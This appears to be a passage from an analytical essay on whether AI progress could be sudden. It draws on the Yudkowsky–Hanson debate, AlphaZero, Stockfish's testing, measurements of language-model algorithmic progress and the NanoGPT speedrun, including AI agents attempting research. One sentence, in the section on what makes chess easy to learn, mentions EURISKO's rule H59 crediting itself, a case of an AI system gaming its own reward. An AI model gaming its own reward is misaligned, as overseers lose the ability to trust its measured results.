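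The figure of 125 million bits isn't a firm upper limit either. It depends on the guess that half the difference concerns the brain, and it leaves out everything that people share with chimpanzees. If chimpanzees already have most of what matters, the relevant information could be anywhere in the genome, which holds about 6 billion bits. The length of a description also depends on what interprets it, as with the programs in Solomonoff's theory, and DNA needs a living cell to interpret it. But many genetic differences probably have no effect on thought, so the true figure could be far smaller. Nielsen acknowledged that his estimate might be much too high and that what people share with chimpanzees might matter most, though he guessed that the most interesting principles lay in the difference.

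He favoured looking for a simple algorithm, mainly because optimistic researchers tend to discover more. But he did not believe anyone would ever find an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer. He expected AI to need many simple, powerful ideas, and liked the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the hoped-for developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

### The speed of human evolution

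Nielsen puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at about 5 million years ago, which is only 250,000 generations at twenty years each. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes a related argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain. Evolution could not have produced a separate module for rocket design. This suggests that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can greatly increase its ability, and that a small change to an AI might do the same.

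The AI researcher Paul Christiano has questioned the comparison. He argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so their lack of both is weak evidence of how well a slightly different brain could have done. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they should get partial versions of those abilities much earlier.

Another explanation is culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others argue that people owe their success more to learning from one another, which lets knowledge build up over generations, than to solving problems alone. This fits the long delay between the appearance of modern brains and the invention of farming. It also suggests that the big gain came from people sharing knowledge and did not require a radically better algorithm in each brain.

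But culture needs a brain that can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn anything like a full human language. Byrnes points out that children without a grammatical language to copy can invent one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Culture is also compatible with a general learning algorithm. Cannell, who believes the brain uses one, thinks nearly all the information in an adult mind comes from culture.

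### Pinker's objection to a single scale

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange published on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of one general intelligence that a machine could have more of. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment, so the same basketball move can be clever for a player who wants to win and stupid for one who wants to lose. He concludes that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He therefore expects no "wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets, and sees no reason why the best automatic driver should also be a good babysitter.

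One reply is that IQ tests seem to measure something general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called g. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people but denies that anyone can usefully extend it to superhuman machines. He compares it to a total score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers are often good at fencing and shooting too, but the score does not explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete.

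Aaronson, a computer scientist, gave an example of superintelligence instead of a definition. He said that an AI that thought exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster, would clearly qualify. Pinker replied that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. He added that experiments would still take time. Aaronson answered the first point that a copy of Einstein would already have his talent for finding the promising theories. That seems right, but it does not make experiments any faster.

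Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why a single machine should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. A computer can do all three because they are all forms of computation. Pinker is right that success always depends on the goal, but his conclusion only follows if each goal needs its own mechanism. One learner could acquire many skills, and the general-purpose model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem does not look like a specialised tool. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either.

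### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Byrnes is one of the few current researchers who expect a single discovery to bring superintelligence. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex repeats a similar unit about 100 million times, and the many theories of what its layers do contradict one another. He concludes that nobody has yet found the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks today's language models lack it, rely instead on enormous computing power and engineering, and will never become superintelligent.

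Once an AI with this core does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. By his account, AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, puts the equivalent gap for language models at millions of person-years. He guesses that this step would take at most two years, and that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. In 2025 he thought all this was probably 5 to 25 years away.

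He expects such a sharp change because the new AI would have to learn from scratch instead of imitating human text, so it would look worse than existing language models for most of its development. By the time it reached human-level understanding, the hard part of developing it would be over. Developers could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

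Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly, mostly because of the discovery itself. This jump does not depend on Good's loop of recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes argued in 2025 that such an algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because an idea can be simple in hindsight but hard to discover. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. He also expected language models to remain research aids comparable to programming libraries and search engines. That prediction is harder to believe now that agents have formalised Fermat's Last Theorem largely on their own.

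The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. He expects weak and inefficient versions of any new approach to come first, probably on large computing clusters and in combination with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research. He also notes that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took years of research.

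Another commenter argued that because natural selection proceeds by small steps that must each be useful, the brain's algorithm probably combines perhaps 20 innovations that each help on their own. By that reasoning, engineers who had found only some of them should already have a useful AI. The commenter conceded that one of the 20 might bring most of the benefit. Someone else pointed out that a copied steam engine may not run until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the original gradually. Byrnes replied that partial versions might work, but not well enough to do anything that language models cannot.

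Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the cortex holds the missing secret. One thought it does roughly what language models do, and that the important difference is in the deeper parts of the brain. Another cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. In another reply, a reader suggested that parts of the algorithm might lie outside the genes, in the machinery that builds the brain.

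The best reason to think the brain has something engineers lack is how little data it needs. Pinker noted that GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, equivalent to some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated a person's language input at about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 took in roughly 2,500 times as much. He observed that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less than other people and are still fully intelligent.

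The gap has other possible explanations. Patel suggested that larger networks might close it, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and he estimated that the leading models have around 5 trillion adjustable numbers. Evolution may also have built into children some of what networks have to learn from data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) started an argument about whether the comparison is fair.

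The brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but Byrnes's forecast also requires the brain's algorithm to be simple and the last steps towards it to be quick. The evidence for simplicity is mixed, and there is little evidence that the last steps would be quick. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He gave about a 10% chance that a smaller jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress, would happen before AI could fully automate its own research.

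## Chess programs: one algorithm against many small improvements

Chess allows a cleaner comparison than the brain, because people have built both kinds of program and made them play each other. In 2011 Kruel asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. Meep, a program that Joel Veness, David Silver and others described in 2009, had already come part of the way. It began with random settings, learned by playing against itself and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. But people had chosen which features of a position it considered, and it relied on a conventional chess search.

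In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. This DeepMind program started from random moves and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It was a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself Go earlier that year.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses both to look ahead. Training repeats the same steps:

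1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each following one line of play. They favour moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these.
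3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

In step 4, the training procedure changes the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second, summed over all moves a, penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third penalises extreme parameter values, and c sets how strongly.

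The loop works because a player who looks ahead does better than one who moves on first impressions. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, but the search finds that the move is strong and spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's estimate towards 60%. In the next similar position, the search starts with that move near the top of its list and can use its 800 simulations to explore what follows.

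AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years just to play the games, so the training was as fast as Kruel's "overnight" only because thousands of chips ran at once.

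After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Counting each draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64%, the expected score for a player with a 100-point lead in Elo, the measure of strength used in chess. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not compare the algorithms alone.

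AlphaZero also won 90 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and lost eight. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, yet the same network design and almost the same settings worked for both. The learning algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network for each game, and the chess copy could not play shogi.

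### Why its gains level off

AlphaZero's loop has the kind of feedback that Yudkowsky described with k, since each improvement in the network helps produce the next. But the loop changes only the network's parameters, while people choose the learning rule, the size of the network and the number of simulations. Once the network can predict what 800 simulations will find, p is close to π and training on the search results improves the network little. Chess also imposes a limit. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and very strong programs do draw most of their games. Silver and colleagues note that this compresses the differences between ratings.

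The training run fits this explanation. AlphaZero went from random moves to Stockfish's level in the first 300,000 training steps, and after 400,000 more it led by only about 100 points. (Its developers also reduced the size of the adjustments three times during training, which would flatten the curve in any case.)

People designed the improvements that led to AlphaZero, mostly by removing parts of earlier versions. The original AlphaGo learned from human games, AlphaGo Zero did without them, and AlphaZero dropped the tricks that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaZero itself never designed a better program. A system can therefore improve itself very quickly within one design without starting Good's loop, in which machines design better machines.

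### How Stockfish tests a change

Kruel would have called the Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero an expert system. It scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a carefully tuned weight. Its alpha-beta search skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, and programmers had added dozens of chess-specific shortcuts to the search.

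Stockfish is open source, so anyone can propose a change, and volunteers lend their computers to test it. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to submit one idea at a time. The new version plays the old one in short games, with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it plays games six times as long. Maintainers then review the code and may still reject it, especially if it adds a lot of complexity for a small gain. For a change that simplifies the program, the tests only have to show that it does little or no harm.

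The number of games depends on the results. The testing system, Fishtest, compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change adds 0 points and that it adds 2, by computing a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [P(results if the gain is 2) / P(results if the gain is 0)]

The change passes when the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, the test stops when the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which keeps the risk of each kind of mistake at about 5%. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system analyses games in pairs, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. It measures the hypothetical gains in a form of Elo that adjusts for the number of draws, and it checks for volunteers' machines that return suspicious results.

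The typical gain is small. A change from February 2026 let the program make more use of a shortcut called null-move pruning when its position was improving. The shortcut abandons a line of play if a player would be doing well enough even after passing a turn. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records 23,291 wins, 22,895 losses and 43,286 draws in the short games. That is a net gain of one win in every 226 games, or about 1.5 Elo points. The longer test took another 95,880 games and gave nearly the same figure.

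Sometimes a change fails one test and passes another. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) describes a change that failed after 376,800 short games, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses, but passed in very long ones. The developers wrote that they did not know why it seemed to do better with more time. They can use Fishtest to find out whether a change works even when nobody understands it.

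These tiny gains add up. A forum post called *Stockfish developmental progess on pause* put the program about 365 points above version 7 in October 2020. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 50 points for version 16 over version 15, and later gains of up to 46 points each for versions 17 and 18. At 1.5 points per change, a gain of 46 takes about thirty successful changes. The releases show steady progress and no explosion, as one would expect when a stronger chess program does not make its programmers better at programming.

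### Stockfish takes in a network

The old approach kept producing gains after 2017. Stockfish 11, the last release without a neural network, was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, according to the Stockfish blog. That gain is larger than AlphaZero's lead in the match, although ratings from different matches are only roughly comparable.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Its design, NNUE, came from computer shogi. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 and Hisayori Noda adapted it for Stockfish. The network can quickly update its evaluation after each move, so it works inside a fast alpha-beta search. The wiki reports that it made the program at least 80 Elo points stronger, which is about the gain from fifty typical changes.

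Later versions also learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method. Leela supplied billions of positions for training the network in version 14. In 2023 version 16 dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Version 18 came out in 2026, and its developers can train networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

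This hybrid has led computer chess ever since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports Stockfish's twelfth consecutive win in the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish won that final, in April 2026, by 59–41, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Leela, until then the usual runner-up, lost the September 2025 final with 21 wins, 36 losses and 43 draws (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). Reckless then replaced it as challenger.

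Neither approach won on its own. People still refine Stockfish's search one small change at a time, but much of its judgement of positions comes from a general learning algorithm. Its hand-written chess knowledge has fallen out of use, as Cyc's hand-written common sense did.

### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the results

When the first AlphaGo succeeded in 2016, Yudkowsky said it confirmed his side of the debate on large and small insights. Hanson replied in *How different AGI software* that a Go program is a narrow product, and that one innovation can easily make a big difference to a single product. A system that could do nearly every mental task in an economy would be more like a nation, whose growth reflects the average effect of very many innovations. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to assemble a dataset of software innovations and show that unusually large and general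 ones were common.

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the program had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and had played better as a result. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and components from many companies to matter more than architecture, yet one laboratory had succeeded with a simpler architecture and no human games. In about two years, computers had gone from no match for professionals to far better than them, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

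Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, powerful tool, like the standard methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Computer science had produced many such tools, each superhuman at its own task. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he expected broad intelligence to need such combinations too. He also repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, an estimate that now looks far too long.

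Chess provides a little of the data that Hanson had asked for. If the network added 80 of the 365 points that Stockfish had gained since version 7, that one change brought over a fifth of the progress, and many small ones brought most of the rest. A reader of *How different AGI software* described a similar pattern in Arimaa, a board game played with chess pieces. The winning program had gained about 400 points in a year, with a couple of changes worth 80 each, a few worth 25 to 35, and many small ones. These figures are closer to Hanson's view of innovation, but they come from programs that people were already improving in small steps. AlphaZero started from scratch and would look like a much larger single advance.

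How big the lump looks also depends on how people measure it. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later debated whether AlphaGo had been as big a jump as Yudkowsky thought, Christiano asked him whether neural networks show up as a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Two long-running rating lists differ on this. On one, the top rating rose by 38 points in 2020, close to its yearly average since 2006, but on the other it rose by 125, the most in any year.

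Yudkowsky's argument about a single laboratory has held up less well. He suggested that others could not build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. But the Leela volunteers reproduced the method for chess, and Stockfish's developers then used what Leela had learned. Secrecy and a short lead did not let one project dominate chess, although DeepMind had published its method and had little reason to defend its lead.

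One of Hanson's readers suggested checking whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over the years without becoming more complex, which would be a fairer test than any single program. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

### What makes chess easy to learn

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the exact rules of chess, so it did not have to discover them. It used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. It could therefore practise in a perfect simulation of chess. It played 44 million games, spending only 40 milliseconds on each move. At an hour per game, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years.

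Having a clear result for each game matters just as much. Unlike EURISKO's rule H59, which credited itself, a chess program can improve its results only by winning or drawing more games. Fishtest also depends on clear results, since nobody could detect a gain of 1.5 points if people disagreed about who had won.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, and replied that people had the same rules and the same clear results but still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. This is a good argument that machines can learn much faster than people when each attempt is quick and easy to repeat. It does not show how fast they would learn where each trial means building a chip or waiting for a patient to recover. Computer-checked mathematics is much closer to chess, because Lean can check definitively whether any proof follows a fixed set of rules. Research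 on AI itself falls in between, since a computer can run the experiments, but large ones are expensive and a higher test score may not mean a better system.

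## Language models: where the progress came from

Language models are a good case for the test that Hanson's reader suggested, because developers have followed roughly the same recipe since about 2018 while the models have become far more capable. Researchers have also tried to measure how much each change to the recipe contributed.

### The recipe

A language model begins as a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most earlier language models used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of it in a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to determine which of them matter for predicting the next one. The design combined attention, which dates from 2014, with methods for training deep networks that other researchers had introduced in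 2015 and 2016.

Developers train the transformer to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They measure its errors by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 represents the same average uncertainty as a choice among about 27 (e^3.28) equally likely tokens.

The loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, provided that they enlarge the model and its training data together. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. For the small transformers in one set of experiments, described below, it was roughly:

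L = 1.9 + a · C^(−0.093)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Ten times as much computation cuts the rest of the loss by about 19%, and cutting the rest in half takes about 1,700 times as much. The exponent varies with the data and with how developers divide text into tokens, but progress by scale alone always takes large increases in computation.

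The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage has become much more important. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from later training alone. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that disappointment with the much larger GPT-4.5 in early 2025 added to doubts about enlarging the first stage.

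In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the usual explanation for the recipe's success. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a subject. The blogger Scott Alexander applies it to language models in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He recalls that many experts expected AI to need slow, specialised work, such as linguists contributing their knowledge of grammar. OpenAI instead put more data and computing power into a general learner. Alexander also quotes a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

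Cyc's failure and Stockfish's discarded evaluation rules both fit the lesson. But the lesson is about hand-written knowledge, so the design of the learner may still matter.

### Replacing the LSTM

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012. They based the estimate on a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, but the analysis could not show which changes were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to try to identify those changes.

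They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old algorithm uses C operations, the new one does equally well with C/f(C), so a gain of 2 halves the number of operations needed.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much computing power the network needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters), the method of encoding the order of the tokens, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Most of the modern versions reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2.

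The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The transformers' loss fell faster as computing power grew. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching 4.4.

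A difference in slope makes the gain grow with scale. Suppose the removable part of the loss is proportional to C^(−α) for an LSTM and to C^(−β) for a transformer, where β is larger than α. Working out how much computing power each needs for the same loss gives:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

For example, if α were three quarters of β, the gain would be proportional to C^(1/4), so 10,000 times as much computing power would increase it tenfold. The gains from the smaller innovations did not grow this way. A transformer with several post-2017 improvements reversed had almost the same slope as a modern one.

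Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these slopes to the computing power of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Dividing computing power better between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
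| The other innovations they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The second row shows the correction of a mistake in an influential 2020 paper, which advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that they should increase the amount of training data as fast as the size of the model.

The main weakness is that the 2023 figure extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ operations to about 10²², which is 100,000 times as many. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. An earlier version of the analysis gave a total of over 20,000, though for somewhat more computing power. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, since the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference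 in slope by 25% either way.

This is good evidence that progress was lumpy, but the transformer's benefits arrived gradually. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77-fold with the computing power of 2017, and the advantage grew as developers built larger models over the following years. Someone who compared the two designs only at a very small scale would have seen a useful but unremarkable improvement. One discovery can therefore account for most of the progress even when the progress looks gradual.

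Reinforcement learning may be another case. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the method matters a great deal for larger models. Beren Millidge's explanation, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and language models had become good enough to do so. If this is right, the second large advance depended on the first, and neither would have achieved much without scale.

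### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, and Millidge argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now select and process text carefully and add material written by other models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of newer training text and newer model designs, using small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model design and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text brought an efficiency gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

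All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach's account. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up as efficiency in a small run. Careful data selection may also help small models most, because large ones have room to learn from messier text.

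Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44, but Patel and Han's joint measurement, a factor of 1.57 a year for six years, comes to only about 15. As in the ablations, combining the improvements' separate effects overstates what they do together.

The importance of data further supports Lenat's knowledge principle. It also means that the "single principle" accounts for less of the progress, because much of the recent improvement came from choosing what the learning algorithm should learn.

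### The race to train GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, documents small improvements in much more detail. Competitors try to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of text. Anyone who sets a new record has to publish the code, so others can see what changed.

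The record time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026 it was about 1 minute 26 seconds. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records from 36 contributors up to then and sorted them by how original each idea was and where it came from.

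The total speed-up was 31-fold. Techniques imported directly from other work contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. Most of the early records came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew. One was a 30% speed-up that came mainly from switching to a newly released software library. The only idea METR rated a breakthrough was Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

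Each later gain was small. From the nineteenth record in January 2025 to the eighty-second in April 2026, the training time fell by 57%, an average of about 1.3% per record, and no single change contributed more than 8%. In a second study, published in July, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most successful competitors and estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. Surprisingly, the effort per 1% hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

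Progress in the speedrun looks much more like Hanson's picture than Gundlach's findings do. But the contest favours small changes. Competitors start with a transformer, so they cannot rediscover it, and the model's size is fixed, so improvements that help only at a larger scale don't show up. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds no change in the speedrun that clearly works better as models grow.

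He also finds that his own experiments may have missed something. For 2019 to 2023, his team's results predict a gain of 2.85 at this scale, while the speedrun's rate of progress implies 6.77. Some of the difference probably comes from tricks that work only in the contest. The rest may come from small improvements that the earlier study did not test, in which case the 12% in its table is too low.

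AI agents have contributed a little. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR judged all four ideas fairly shallow, though no shallower than many recent human ones. One agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

METR then let six models work on the problem alone, spending up to $10,000 per run on the models and their experiments. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Human labour would have cost roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Two older models appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer described the two best models' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about half of their speed-up.

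Agents did better on a separate track, where competitors may change only the optimiser and related settings and try to use as few training steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents relied heavily on methods that people had just published. When Prime Intellect told them to use only new ideas, none of those ideas worked. In June 2026 Yiping Wang announced that AI-driven work by a company called Recursive had cut the main track's record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a larger gain of about 3%.

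### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the overall yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Ho collects several in his article, including his own and one by Aaron Scher, and adds his current best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | First stage of training | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the first stage | 6× (2× to 50×) |
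| Scher, 2025 | Mostly the first stage | 16× |
| Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | Algorithms at GPT-2's scale, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Data and design in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also quotes a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

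The three lowest figures come from experiments, and the higher ones mostly from comparing models that companies have released. They differ partly because the experiments leave out reinforcement learning, and Gundlach's two figures also leave out better data. Even estimates from a single contest can differ. Gundlach's 1.6× is based on the number of arithmetic operations, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, which includes gains from getting more work out of the same chips.

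Comparisons of released models have few reliable data points because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used. Comparing different developers' models can also exaggerate the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, apparently with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year. Ho's 2024 analysis assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and a later critique found that this could have inflated its estimate of the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

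Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only because the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

Scale adds a deeper problem, because measured progress depends on which models researchers compare new ones with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new but trains ever larger transformers of one fixed, efficient type. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

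Ho's best guess, a gain of 10× a year, looks implausible at first because it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Using similar reasoning, he thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain most of the gap, but he is not sure they are large enough to do so. Efficiency seems to have risen severalfold a year for the leading models, and much more slowly for anyone who kept training small ones. If the leading models' gains came mainly from scale, AI researchers would find it harder to speed up progress without more computing power.

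### One scale or many

Some critics doubt that this progress is an increase in a single thing called intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this view. Like Pinker, they define intelligence in terms of goals and environments. To turn general intelligence into one number, someone would have to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each counts. One reasonable set of weights might rank a chatbot above a chimpanzee and another below, and no fact shows which set is correct. They expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, with superhuman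 ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence, and a high IQ test score is weak evidence that it can do anything else.

They also object that if intelligence has no single scale, it cannot be what grows exponentially in an explosion. This is a fair criticism of many graphs, but not of Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not need a single scale.

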